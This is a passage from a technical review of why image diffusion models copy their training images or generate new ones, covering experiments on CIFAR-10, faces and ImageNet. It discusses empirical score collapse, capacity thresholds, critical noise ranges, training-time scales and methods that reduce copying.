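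They then gave every image in the full CIFAR-10 training set its own label. More than 65% of the generated images were copies, while the same kind of network without labels produced none. The comparison isn't quite even, because the layer that processes the labels adds some weights for each image. Still, a network of roughly this size can evidently store many images. With unique labels, the exact denoiser returns the labelled image whatever the noisy input looks like, whereas a network without labels must also infer which of 50,000 images the input came from, and that seems to be the harder part.

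Copying images demands more of a model than memorising labels. Gu and colleagues note that Inception v3, a classifier with fewer than 25 million weights, can almost memorise the labels of 1.28 million ImageNet images, while EDM, a diffusion model with about 56 million weights, doesn't copy the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. An ImageNet label is one of 1,000 classes, or about 10 bits, whereas a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers.

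Bertrand and colleagues trained a U-Net with 34 million weights on sets of 10 to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared its learned velocity field with the exact one. With 10 images the two fields were nearly identical, and the error grew with the size of the training set. Networks trained on 500 to 3,000 images already had noticeable errors but still reproduced training images. From about 3,000 images on, the average distance from a generated image to the nearest training image rose substantially.

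### Two networks with no training images in common

A low copy rate shows that the output is new, but not that the network has learned anything beyond its training set. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) devised a stricter test in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They removed near-duplicates from a collection of face photographs, reduced to 80 × 80 pixels, and took two subsets with no images in common. They trained a U-Net with 7.6 million weights on each subset, then generated images from both networks, starting from the same noise.

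With 1 to 100 training images, each network returned images from its own subset, so the two outputs differed. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled the closest images in either subset. If each network had learned the exact empirical score of its subset, the two would have generated different training images.

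The denoising errors also changed as the training set grew. With the smallest sets, the error was low on training images and high on test images. With 100,000 training images, the two errors matched at every noise level. The experiment gave similar results with bedrooms instead of faces, and with a simpler convolutional network of 700,000 weights. That network needed only 20,000 bedroom images per subset at 32 × 32 pixels.

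Larger images require more data, but not in proportion to their size. Kadkhodaie and colleagues increased the resolution from 20 × 20 to 160 × 160 and enlarged the network to match. Going from 80 × 80 to 160 × 160 needed much less additional data than going from 40 × 40 to 80 × 80. They suggest that once the coarse content of an image is known, its fine details take fewer examples to learn.

From some starting points, however, the two trajectories separate about halfway through sampling and end at different faces. More importantly, the test measures only variance, meaning how much the learned function depends on the choice of training images. It can't detect a bias that both networks share, so two networks that always produced the same wrong face would pass. Kadkhodaie and colleagues cite the quality of the generated images as evidence against a large bias, but note that good-looking images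 don't guarantee a small one.

In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) varied the networks instead of the data. They started pairs of models from the same noise, used samplers that add no randomness, and counted how often the two outputs matched, meaning that a copy-detection network gave them a similarity above 0.6. The seven models, all trained on CIFAR-10, included U-Nets and a transformer, and differed in their training methods, samplers and noise schedules. Even the pair of models with the fewest matches produced matching images 70% of the time. Generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, two older types of generative model, showed no such agreement.

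When Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the training set, the different models' outputs agreed closely for small and large sets, and less for sizes in between. On small sets, all the models approximate the same empirical score, and their outputs match those of the exact formula. On large sets, the outputs agree again but are new images, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models have learned the true distribution.

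They supported this with two tests in which the true distribution was known. On mixtures of low-dimensional Gaussians, the error in the learned score fell as the number of training points grew. They also treated a trained model's distribution as the true one, generated a training set from it, and trained a second model on that set. The two models matched on 80% of starting noises. This second test is a favourable case, because a network of the same type had produced the target distribution. Agreement on photographs is weaker evidence, since different networks could share some of their errors.

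Agreement also fell when the models filled in missing parts of an image, a task they had not been trained for. U-Nets still agreed with other U-Nets, and transformers with other transformers, but the two types agreed much less with each other. One explanation Zhang and colleagues offer is that the sampler then gives the networks inputs unlike those in training, and the training data no longer determine the outputs for such inputs.

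### Why photographs suit the networks

Something other than the data must explain how 100,000 faces can determine a function of thousands of variables. Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for it in the Jacobian of the denoiser. Their networks have no additive constants, so multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. This lets them write the denoiser exactly as

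D(x) = Σₖ gₖ (eₖ·x) eₖ,

where the eₖ are the eigenvectors of the Jacobian at x, which is approximately symmetric, and the gₖ are its eigenvalues. The network splits the noisy image into patterns eₖ, keeps those with gₖ near 1, and suppresses those with gₖ near 0. Unlike the Gaussian denoiser, it chooses different patterns for each image.

For the best possible denoiser, the Jacobian equals the covariance of the clean image given x, divided by σ², so it shows which features of the image remain uncertain. Once the empirical score has collapsed, nothing remains uncertain and the Jacobian of the exact denoiser is practically zero. The network trained on 100,000 faces instead kept a limited set of wave-like patterns, some following the contours of the face and others filling the smooth areas. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call such a set a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis, and propose that the networks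 favour these bases whatever the data and that photographs happen to suit them.

They tested the proposal on three kinds of artificial data. The first consisted of smooth regions separated by smooth contours, for which mathematicians already knew that bases of this kind are nearly optimal. Suppose that an ideal denoiser keeps the M patterns whose coefficients exceed the noise. Each one it keeps adds an error of σ², and each one it drops adds the square of its coefficient. If the k-th largest squared coefficient falls as k^(−(α+1)), where α measures the smoothness, then M grows as σ^(−2/(α+1)). Both sources of error are then proportional to

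σ^(2α/(α+1)).

The trained networks closely matched this rate for several values of α.

The second dataset was chosen to make harmonic patterns a disadvantage. Each image showed a single disk, and the images varied only in the disk's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and in the brightness of the background. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps five patterns, one for each kind of variation, and has an error of 5σ². The network kept those five but also kept extra waves along the edge of the disk and in the background. The number of extra patterns grew as the noise fell, and the error was higher than 5σ².

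For the third dataset, Kadkhodaie and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every face in the same random way. An ideal denoiser would do as well on these images as on the original faces, because it could undo the shuffle first, but the network did much worse. This rules out any explanation based only on the distances between images, such as the collapse formula, because applying the same shuffle to every image leaves those distances unchanged.

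The experiments are good evidence for the bias in convolutional networks, although Kadkhodaie and colleagues don't define the class of bases mathematically. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports the proposal for convolutional U-Nets but finds that a diffusion transformer doesn't appear to favour harmonic patterns. Transformers also generate new images, and in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues these were often nearly the same as the ones from convolutional networks, so harmonic bases can't be necessary for generalisation. A rival explanation is locality, the tendency of each output pixel to depend mainly on nearby input pixels.

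### When copying gives the lower training loss

Network capacity is a more general explanation, since a network that is too small can't represent the empirical score. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, use this idea to predict when a model will copy. They suppose that training leads to copying when a denoiser of the given size can reach a lower training loss by copying than by generalising.

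Their data come from K well-separated Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, each with variance s² in every direction. Instead of a neural network, they use the exact denoiser of a mixture of M Gaussians and train the centres and the common width, so M measures the size of the model. The model is the true denoiser when M = K and the centres and width are correct, and the empirical denoiser when M = n, the width is zero and there is a centre on each of the n training points.

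The comparison takes three steps:

1. The true denoiser can't tell exactly where in its cluster a noisy point started. In high dimensions, its training loss exceeds the minimum by about ds²σ²/(s² + σ²).
2. Now take a denoiser that averages over only M of the n training points. It has almost no error on those M points. On each of the others it returns a wrong point or an average of several, with a squared error of C·ds², where C lies between 1 and 2. Its average excess loss is therefore C(1 − M/n)ds².
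3. The two losses are equal when C(1 − M/n) = σ²/(s² + σ²). Training covers many noise levels, so the right side becomes a weighted average q, which gives the crossover size M* = n(1 − q/C).

The expected squared distance is 2ds² between two points in the same cluster and ds² between a point and the centre of its cluster, which explains the range of C. For example, if all the training took place at σ = s, q would be 0.5. With n = 1,000, copying would then give the lower loss once M exceeded 500 for C = 1, or 750 for C = 2. The dimension cancels out, and M* grows in proportion to n.

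Buchanan and colleagues trained these mixture models for many combinations of n, d and K. As M increased, the models changed abruptly from generalising to copying, and half of the samples were copies at M ≈ 0.8n. Their formula predicted the ratio M/n with an error below 0.0002, including in cases they had held back. But they chose the weighting of the noise levels to fit the observed transitions, so the value 0.8 comes from the fit. The fact that a single ratio worked across different n, d and K still supports the theory. A similar transition occurred with simple artificial images made by colouring pictures of clothes.

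Another solvable model gives a similar scaling. George, Veiga and Macris (2025), in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, study a network whose first layer computes p fixed random functions of the noisy input. Training adjusts only the weights that combine these functions. For Gaussian data, they calculate the training and test errors when n, p and d are all large, and find that the errors depend on the ratios n/d and p/d and on how many noisy versions of each data point the training uses.

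Whether the network can copy at low noise depends on how p compares with n. To copy, it must return yᵢ when the input is near yᵢ. This sets n conditions on each of the d output coordinates, and each coordinate has p adjustable weights. Meeting them all generally requires p to be at least n, or at least nd trained weights in total. The mixture model also needs a number of weights proportional to nd, since each of its M centres consists of d numbers. *Provable Separations Between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Ye et al., 2026) proves that, for neural networks more generally, the size needed to represent the empirical score grows with n, while the true score has a more compact representation. Consistent with this, removing some of a diffusion transformer's weights reduced its copying without harming image quality.

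The results of Gu and colleagues agree only roughly with this scaling. At 32 × 32 and 16 × 16 pixels, the largest sets that their standard network copied both contain about 3.1 million pixel values, as expected if the limit depends on nd. At 8 × 8, the total is only half as large. The number of weights alone doesn't determine how much a real network can copy either, since the number of weights per copied pixel value varies between networks. Their widest network has 219 million weights, so the standard one has about 35 million, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width. The ratio is then 11 weights per copied pixel value for the standard network and 14 for the widest, but between 22 and 45 for the deepest, which has 138 million weights. The mixture model needs only 0.8, although its threshold of 50% copies is also easier to reach.

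Capacity doesn't fully explain why large networks produce new images, either. Favero and colleagues found that networks with more than enough capacity to copy still generalise first and copy only later in training. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues found that copying starts later when the training set is larger. So the largest training set that a network copies depends on how long it trains. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) observe that researchers still don't know how capacity, training and architecture interact. They argue for studying what a model learns before it starts to memorise, not only why it doesn't copy.

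### Stable blends of training examples

At training set sizes between those that lead to copying and those that lead to new images, some models repeatedly generate the same image even though it isn't in the training set. Research on associative memory offers an explanation. An associative memory, such as a Hopfield network, stores patterns as low points of an energy function. Starting from a damaged pattern, it moves downhill until it reaches a stored one. If it stores too many patterns, they interfere and create new low points that match none of them. These are called spurious states, and some are mixtures of stored patterns.

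The empirical denoiser is closely related to a modern version of this system, the dense associative memory. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) describes its update rule, which compares the input with every stored pattern, converts the similarities into weights with a softmax, and returns the weighted average. If the patterns all have the same length, this is the formula for the empirical denoiser, with the training points as the stored patterns. The energy corresponds to −log p̂(x; σ), and the score points towards lower energy.

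*Memorization to Generalization* (2025) uses this correspondence to describe three stages. With little data, each training point has its own basin of attraction, the region from which trajectories lead to it. As the training set grows, spurious states appear at the boundary between copying and generalisation. With still more data, the separate low points are replaced by continuous surfaces of new samples. Because almost all trajectories under the exact empirical score end on training points, spurious states must come from the network's errors.

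Pham shows the stages with points drawn from a circle. A network trained on two points has two separate energy basins. With nine points, new energy minima appear where there are no data. With 1,000 points, the low-energy region is a continuous ring, close to the exact solution for unlimited data.

Pham uses two distances to find spurious states in images. A generated image counts as memorised if it is very close to a training image. It counts as spurious if it is not close to a training image but is very close to another generated image, because the model has produced nearly the same image from different noise. All other images count as generalised. For each training set, Pham generated four times as many images as the set contained. The experiments covered handwritten digits, pictures of clothes, CIFAR-10 and churches, with 30 training set sizes across each transition.

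In all four collections, the share of memorised images fell and that of generalised images rose as the training set grew. The share of spurious images was small and rose then fell around the transition, peaking at 4,896 training images for churches. Wider networks went through the same stages at larger training sets, in line with the effect of width that Gu and colleagues found.

Like copies, spurious images also had larger basins of attraction on average than generalised images, and the energy around them curved upwards in more directions. As the training set grew, the basins of memorised images shrank towards the size of those around spurious images.

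The measured share of spurious images depends on how many images are generated and on the thresholds used. When Pham generated eight times as many images as the training set contained, instead of four, more of them counted as spurious, because a repeated image is detectable only if it appears at least twice. For churches, Pham set a strict limit for copies by inspecting the images, so the spurious category may include distorted copies that appear twice as well as true blends. Kadkhodaie and colleagues saw both kinds of image near the transition. Their distorted faces each resembled a single training image, while a network trained on 100 bedroom images combined patches from several.

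Models that no longer copy their training images can still be more similar to them than to other images from the same source. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) compares a model's similarity to its training images with its similarity to held-out images. Similarity to the training images relative to the held-out images grew with model size and training length, while similarity to the held-out images did not fall.

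## The noise levels at which trained networks copy

A trained network computes a different function at each noise level, so it can be close to the empirical score at some levels and far from it at others. The levels at which the empirical score collapses onto single training images differ from those at which a network fits that score, and from those at which sampling determines what the final image will show. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the empirical score has largely collapsed at σ ≈ 2.25 and copies more reliably as the noise falls. A network trained on the same images copies mainly at intermediate noise levels and hardly at all at the lowest ones.

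### Where networks fit the exact score

Bertrand and colleagues measured the error of their CIFAR-10 networks on noisy training images and found two peaks. The first is around t = 0.15, or σ ≈ 5.7, where the exact field begins to single out one training image. The second is near t = 1, where σ approaches zero and the exact field grows without bound. This second peak need not reflect a large error in the image, because the velocity error is the denoiser error divided by 1 − t. At t = 0.99, a barely visible difference between two denoised images becomes a velocity difference a hundred times larger.

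The fit also depends on which inputs are tested. Nearly all training inputs lie in thin shells of radius σ√d around the training images. Song and colleagues call the union of these shells the supervised region and everything outside it the extrapolated region. The network receives practically no training in the extrapolated region but has to produce outputs there during sampling.

Song and colleagues compared the two regions on ImageNet, using images compressed to 4,096 numbers and transformers of four sizes. Larger networks were closer to the exact empirical score in the supervised region but further from it on inputs taken from sampling trajectories. They call this pattern selective underfitting.

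Moving away from the empirical score improves a network if it brings the network closer to the true score. Song and colleagues tested this with 100 draws from a 20-dimensional Gaussian, whose true score is known. The network converged to the empirical score on noisy training points, while its distance from the true score there stopped falling. But it approached the true score on noisy draws from the whole distribution.

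They also found that sampling trajectories leave the shells soon after the start. Any sampler that generates new images must do this. If a new image is at distance r from a training image, its noisy version is typically √(r² + σ²d) away from that training image, which is more than the shell's radius of σ√d. Leaving the shells therefore doesn't explain how the network generates new images.

Selective underfitting describes a trend with model size, and doesn't mean that large networks fit the empirical score completely in the supervised region. A network that did would have almost no denoising error on training images at moderate noise and a large error on new ones. The networks that Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained on 100,000 face images had equal errors on training and new images at every noise level.

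A network's outputs outside the shells can change while its fit inside them stays the same. Song and colleagues studied REPA, a technique that trains a network's internal features to match those of a separate image-recognition network. REPA barely changed the outputs on noisy training images, but it changed the outputs on sampling inputs much more and improved FID considerably. Similarly, at equal training loss, networks with more convolutional layers had a better FID than transformers, although transformers reached a low loss with less computation.

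Sampling inputs also differ from noisy versions of held-out images. *Beyond Sample Copying* compares the denoised outputs for sampling inputs, noisy training images and noisy held-out images, using features from an image-recognition network. At low noise, the outputs for sampling inputs were less similar to real images than the outputs for either kind of noisy image. This difference shrank with longer training and larger models. A network's error on held-out images is therefore an imperfect guide to its behaviour during sampling.

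### Copying in a single denoising step

Dodson and colleagues tested copying at each noise level. They added noise to CIFAR-10 test images, denoised each in one step, and applied the usual one-third distance test to the output. The network trained on all 50,000 images produced no copies at any level. The network trained on 1,000 images produced copies for σ between about 0.6 and 12. Its copy rate peaked at about 26% for σ between 1.1 and 5.3. The rate fell almost to zero at very low noise, where the exact denoiser copies nearly every time.

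The same network copied in 92.2% of complete sampling runs. This rate can be much higher than the 26% peak for a single step because each step affects the next. A noisy test image still contains evidence of its own content, which makes the network less likely to copy a training image. A sampling run starts without such evidence, and each step towards a training image makes the next input look more like a noisy version of that image.

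The gap between errors on training and held-out images is also largest at intermediate noise. *Beyond Sample Copying* measures it as

G(σ) = (L_val(σ) − L_train(σ))/L_train(σ),

where the two losses are squared denoising errors on held-out and training images. In EDM and its successor EDM2, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, G was largest at intermediate σ and dropped sharply on both sides. It grew with model size and training time and was smaller for larger training sets. With enough training, the held-out error itself began to rise at these levels.

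A simple model of an imperfect network shows why the gap closes at both ends. Suppose that the network learns the denoiser for training points blurred by a Gaussian of width δ. With σ̃² = σ² + δ², its output is

D_δ(x; σ) = (δ²x + σ²D̂(x; σ̃))/σ̃².

When σ is much smaller than δ, the output is almost x itself, so the error is just the added noise, whether x comes from a training image or a new one. When σ is very large, the output is close to the dataset mean in both cases. The network can denoise training images differently from new ones only at noise levels between these extremes.

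### Where the final image is decided

Bertrand and colleagues built a hybrid sampler to find out which noise levels matter for the finished image. It follows the exact field for the training set from t = 0 to a chosen time τ, then follows a trained network to t = 1. It returns training images when τ = 1 and is the ordinary trained model when τ = 0. They started from the same 256 noise images for every τ and used LPIPS, which compares features from an image classifier, to measure the distance from each result to the nearest training image.

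On both CIFAR-10 and 64 × 64-pixel CelebA faces, the hybrid sampler's images were as far from the training set as the ordinary model's for τ up to 0.2 (σ = 4), and the distance fell at larger τ. From τ = 0.4 (σ = 1.5), the hybrid sampler produced almost the same image as the exact field alone, even though it used the network for the rest of the run.

At σ = 4, the exact field for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images points mostly towards one image. The hybrid sampler still produces new images when the network takes over there, because the network receives only the current point, which is mostly noise, and not the direction in which the exact field was moving it. If the i-th largest variance in natural images is roughly proportional to 1/i, only about five of the 3,072 principal directions of CIFAR-10 have more variance than the noise at σ = 4, and they hold about a quarter of the total variance. At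 σ = 1.5, about 40 directions do, and they hold half of it. The network can therefore determine most of the image at σ = 4 but much less at σ = 1.5.

Bertrand and colleagues conclude that generalisation arises early in sampling and that errors near t = 1 can't explain it. The experiment shows that errors at low noise are not sufficient for new images. They are still necessary, because a network that produced a new image down to σ = 0.1 and then followed the exact score would return a training image. To generate new images, the network must therefore depart from the exact score at intermediate noise levels and continue to do so at lower ones.

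Song and colleagues ran a similar test on ImageNet. They added noise to 200 training images at various levels and let their largest transformer denoise them completely. The test is nearly the same as the hybrid sampler, because points that follow the exact field down to σ are distributed like noisy training images. When the added noise was below σ = 4, sampling consistently returned to the original image. They take this as evidence that the network has memorised the training images in the supervised region.

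Their numerical criterion is too lenient to prove this. A result counts as memorised if the original is the nearest training image, which can happen even when the sampler uses the true score. Suppose the data were Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in 4,096 dimensions. Starting from y + 4z, the ODE with the true score ends at (y + 4z)/√17, about 79 away from y. The nearest of 1.28 million other training points would be about 86 away, so the result would count as memorised although it is mostly new. The example images in the paper are better evidence, since they look like the originals.

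Dodson and colleagues switched between two trained networks instead of combining a network with the exact field. They generated 256 images with the network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, except within one range of noise levels, where they used the network trained on 50,000. They then repeated the test with the two networks swapped.

| Noise levels at which the other network took over | Copy rate, mainly the 1,000-image network | Copy rate, mainly the 50,000-image network |
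|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0% |
| σ above 8.4 | 93.0% | 0% |
| σ from 0.14 to 8.4 | 0% | 92.2% |
| σ below 0.14 | 91.0% | 0% |

The network used between σ = 0.14 and σ = 8.4 determines whether the result is a copy. Above 8.4 the two networks behave almost identically, and below 0.14 both only remove the remaining noise from an image that is already fixed. The exact score, unlike the trained networks, would still replace the image below 0.14.

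The middle range is wide, covering eight of the 18 noise levels in EDM's sampling schedule and about three quarters of its training draws. An appendix gives the range's limits as 0.06 and 5.3 instead, so the boundaries are approximate. Exchanging the networks only between about 1.1 and 5.3 changed some but not all of the images. The hybrid experiment suggests a similar range, with most of the change between σ = 4 and σ = 1.5.

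Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, ran the face networks of Kadkhodaie and colleagues with a 250-step sampler that adds fresh noise during sampling. Two runs with the same added noise produced very similar final images, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. When the added noise differed, the images were unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.02. The starting noise had little effect. Among runs with the same added noise, the similarity was 0.93 when the starting noise was also the same and 0.89 when it differed.

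Emmerling and colleagues then replaced the added noise in one fifth of the steps at a time. Replacing it in the first or last fifth changed the final face significantly less than replacing it in the middle. During the first 50 steps, the networks' denoised outputs resembled a vague average face whatever the noise, and after about 200 steps most faces changed only slightly. This agrees with the exchange experiment, but the ranges can't be matched exactly because Emmerling and colleagues divided the run by steps and not by σ. Networks trained on only 500 butterfly pictures each did not show the early robustness.

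### Concentration and coverage

Dodson and colleagues explain the middle range by the concentration of the posterior weights and by coverage, which is the probability that a noisy new image falls inside at least one of the shells around the training images. A network can learn to copy a training image when given a new input only if the exact denoiser does so and training includes similar inputs.

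The "danger zone", as Dodson and colleagues call it, is the range of noise levels where coverage is high and the weights are concentrated. At higher noise, coverage is still high but the weights are spread out, so fitting the exact denoiser does no harm. The weights remain concentrated at lower noise, but the shells are so small that noisy new images fall outside them.

The width of the shells gives a rough estimate of the noise levels at which coverage and the concentration of the weights are both high. Each shell is defined to contain at least 98.65% of the noisy copies of its training image. For d = 3,072, it extends from 53.1σ to 57.7σ. A noisy new image whose nearest training image is at distance r is typically √(r² + 3,072σ²) from that training image, so it falls inside the shell if r is less than about 16σ. In a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the nearest neighbour is typically about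 22 away, so coverage is lost below about σ = 1.4. The weights are concentrated below about σ = 2.25. Coverage and concentration are therefore both high between roughly 1.4 and 2.25, which is inside the range where the small network copied most.

Below σ ≈ 0.2, the shells around CIFAR-10 images no longer overlap. Dodson and colleagues prove that if training included only inputs inside such separate shells, infinitely many denoisers would minimise the loss. They would all return the right training image inside each shell and could do anything elsewhere. Actual training can also produce inputs outside the shells, which makes the minimiser unique. These inputs are so rare that they have almost no influence, so the architecture and training procedure determine what the network does with new images.

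Concentration and coverage indicate the noise levels at which a network could learn to copy, but whether it does also depends on its capacity and training time. For 50,000 images, the same estimates place the danger zone between r/16 and r/12, where r is the typical distance to the nearest training image. This zone is narrower than the one for 1,000 images, yet the network trained on 50,000 images produced no copies.

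### Leaving out the middle range in training

If networks learn to copy in the danger zone, training less there should reduce copying. Dodson and colleagues tested this on 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of cars, for which the concentration and coverage curves cross near σ = 1.9. They trained EDM for 40,000 steps without noise levels between 1 and 5, which removes only about 15% of EDM's usual training draws. They compared this training with normal training and with a method from Yoon and colleagues that adds 2,000 images of pure noise as a second class.

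| Training on 2,000 cars | Copy rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 78.8% | 3.72 |
| With a class of noise images | 9.0% | 2.58 |
| Without σ from 1 to 5 | 0.7% | 2.35 |

The sampler still passes through the noise levels omitted from training. The network takes σ as an input, so at those levels it must extend what it learned at higher and lower noise. The result is evidently accurate enough to generate cars but not to reproduce particular ones.

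A second experiment used 1,024 greyscale faces from CelebA and a DDPM network with 1,000 noise steps. Normal training gave a copy rate of 75%. The danger zone covered σ from about 0.55 to 1.3, or roughly steps 125 to 325. Leaving out steps 100 to 350 reduced the copy rate to 9%, steps 100 to 275 to 13%, and steps 100 to 200 to 43%. The last result shows that even the low-noise part of the range, where the posterior weights are most concentrated, contributes to copying. Less copying did not always come with better image quality, and the best compromises came from leaving out a narrower range in the middle, such as steps 150 to 250.

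The experiments used small training sets, from which normally trained networks copy heavily. They show that the middle range of noise levels causes much of this copying, but they don't test whether omitting that range from training would harm a large model that already produces new images.

### Widening the supervised region

Song and colleagues did the reverse and gave the network more training in places where it would normally have to extrapolate. The training set usually serves two purposes, and they used a different set for each. A fixed set of 100,000 ImageNet images, 100 per class, defined the empirical score that the network had to learn. A second set, which contained the first, supplied the images to which they added noise. They enlarged the second set in stages up to the whole ImageNet training set of about 1.28 million images.

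For an input made from an image outside the first set, the correct output under this objective is still an average over the first set. At low noise, this average is the nearest of those 100,000 images. To avoid computing it at every training step, the researchers drew one image from the first set with probabilities equal to the posterior weights and used it as the target. This changes the loss only by a constant.

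When the two sets were identical, as in normal training, the networks generated new images. As the second set grew, the networks copied more images from the first set. This happened with both a transformer and a U-Net.

The result weakens the idea that networks produce new images only because they are too small to copy. Networks of the same size, trained towards the same empirical score, copied or did not copy depending on the inputs used in training. Widening the region has the same effect as raising coverage at noise levels where the exact score has collapsed.

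The experiment with widened training doesn't explain why normal training leads to good images outside the supervised region. Widened training explicitly teaches the network to replace new images with old ones, so the network unsurprisingly does this during sampling. Song and colleagues call the freedom to do otherwise "freedom of extrapolation" and acknowledge that the mechanism behind successful extrapolation remains unclear.

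### Is memorisation needed at low noise?

Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Generation Require Memorization?* that memorisation is necessary only at low noise. This seems to contradict the exchange experiment. They adapt a result that Vitaly Feldman proved for classifiers in 2020.

Suppose that the data consist of many subpopulations, such as breeds of dog, and that some appear only once among n training images. A breed that appears once may be so rare that ignoring it costs almost nothing, or it may make up about 1/n of all images, in which case ignoring it adds an error of order 1/n. The learner can't tell which, so it does best to fit the single example. For a fixed noise level, Shah and colleagues prove that

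expected error ≥ error on unseen images + τ₁ × error on single examples.

The factor τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)],

where α is the random frequency of a subpopulation. If many subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n, τ₁ is of order 1/n. Noise makes subpopulations overlap, so at high noise they merge into larger groups, few single examples remain, and there is little to gain from fitting them.

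The theory supports the claim only loosely. The lemma on merging covers pairs of Gaussians that differ by a total variation of 1/600 before any noise is added, so they already almost coincide. More importantly, Shah and colleagues treat a low error on single examples as a sign of memorisation. But at low noise, a good denoiser has a low error on every image, because the image is still clearly visible. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a model has to generate copies to be accurate.

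Their training method, based on an earlier one called ambient diffusion, tests the idea more directly. They choose a noise level σ_a and, before training begins, make one noisy copy ỹᵢ = yᵢ + σ_a zᵢ of each training image. Below σ_a, the network trains normally on the clean images. Above σ_a, it sees only the fixed noisy copies, with further noise added to reach σ. A share σ_a²/σ² of the total noise variance in the input x was already in the copy, so the expected copy given x is

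(1 − σ_a²/σ²) D(x; σ) + (σ_a²/σ²) x.

The loss replaces D in this expression with the network's output and measures the squared distance between the result and ỹᵢ. With unlimited data, minimising this loss gives the true denoiser, even though training uses no clean images at noise levels above σ_a.

The table compares this method with normal training. A generated image counts as a copy if its similarity to the nearest training image, measured with features from the network DINOv2, exceeds the strictest threshold for that dataset. Shah and colleagues chose σ_a so that the FID would match that of normal training.

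| Data | Training images | FID, normal | FID, ambient | Copies, normal | Copies, ambient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 25.1 | 23.9 | 56.6% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 43.4% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,000 | 14.7 | 14.3 | 0.08% | 0.06% |
| FFHQ faces | 300 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 47.9% | 29.9% |
| FFHQ faces | 1,000 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 33.9% | 7.5% |
| FFHQ faces | 3,000 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 0.46% | 0.42% |
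| Tiny ImageNet | 1,000 | 50.2 | 47.2 | 25.9% | 5.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3,000 | 40.7 | 39.9 | 6.1% | 4.0% |

The method greatly reduces copying for the smallest training sets without worsening FID. It makes little difference for CIFAR-10 and faces at 3,000 images, where exact copies are already rare.

A network trained perfectly with this method would still copy training images. Shah and colleagues prove that sampling with the exact minimiser reaches one of the fixed noisy copies at σ_a. From there, the exact score of the clean images leads to a training image. The benefit must therefore come from imperfect learning. Shah and colleagues suggest that noisy copies are harder to memorise because noise can't be compressed, but they have no complete analysis of the method. Song and colleagues note that the method also works differently from normal training, because its minimiser is no longer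 the empirical score.

The disagreement with Dodson and colleagues is mostly about what counts as low noise. For 300 faces, the useful values of σ_a were between 0.4 and 4, all within the middle range of the exchange experiment. The network copies when σ_a is too low, because the noisy images hardly differ from the clean ones, and also when it is too high, because the network then trains on clean images throughout the middle range. The methods in both papers therefore reduce copying by changing what the network learns at intermediate noise.

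The clean images are still useful at low noise, where the network learns fine detail. When Shah and colleagues trained only on noisy versions of the 300 faces, copies fell further, to 10.6%, but FID rose from 16.2 to 27.9.

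## Why new images come before copies during training

Networks that end up copying their training images usually generate new images first. Two groups found this independently in 2025 and described it with two training times, counted in optimisation steps. At τ_gen the samples become good, and at τ_mem the network starts to copy. In their experiments, τ_gen hardly depends on the number of training images n, while τ_mem grows in proportion to n. If training stops between the two, the network produces new images even when it has more than enough capacity to copy.

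### Two training times on small faces

Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets on greyscale CelebA faces of 32 × 32 pixels, using between 128 and 32,768 images. Their main network had 4 million weights. They trained it by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a fixed learning rate and batches of 512 images, or the whole set if it was smaller. At 40 points during training they generated 10,000 images, measured FID against test faces, and used the one-third distance test to measure the copy rate.

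FID reached its lowest level after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images n, and then stayed flat. The copy rate was zero until about 300n steps. When Bonnaire and colleagues divided each copy rate by its final value and plotted it against τ/n, where τ is the number of training steps, the curves for different n coincided. At 190,000 steps, the network trained on 1,024 images had an FID of 35.1 and made no copies. At 1.62 million steps, 47.2% of the images it generated were copies.

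With these numbers, τ_gen and τ_mem are equal at roughly 330 images. Smaller sets leave no time between the first good samples and the start of copying, and each image beyond 330 adds about 300 steps to that interval. By the same law, a run of τ steps leads to copying only if the set has fewer than about τ/300 images, or about 6,700 for a run of two million steps.

Bonnaire and colleagues also tracked the training and test losses at a single noise level, σ ≈ 0.14. Both losses fell at first, then the test loss rose while the training loss kept falling. The time of this split was again proportional to n. The split always came before the first copies, so a network overfits for a while before sampling returns training images.

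The evidence is weaker for the largest sets. With 32,768 images, the test loss was still close to the training loss after 11 million steps, but the law predicts that copying starts only at about 9.8 million steps. The runs used to compare copy rates lasted one to four million steps, long enough to show copying only for sets of up to about 13,000 images.

Both times are shorter for wider networks. Across three networks with 1, 4 and 16 million weights, τ_gen was inversely proportional to the width, and τ_mem was proportional to n divided by the width. Doubling the width therefore halves both times but doesn't change the training set size at which they coincide. Bonnaire and colleagues caution that three widths are too few to establish how the times depend on network size in general.

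### Repetition does not explain the delay

Copying may start later with a larger training set because the network sees each image less often. With batches of 512, 300n steps amount to about 150,000 passes over a training set of n images, for any n above 512. This would be consistent with copying requiring that many views of each image.

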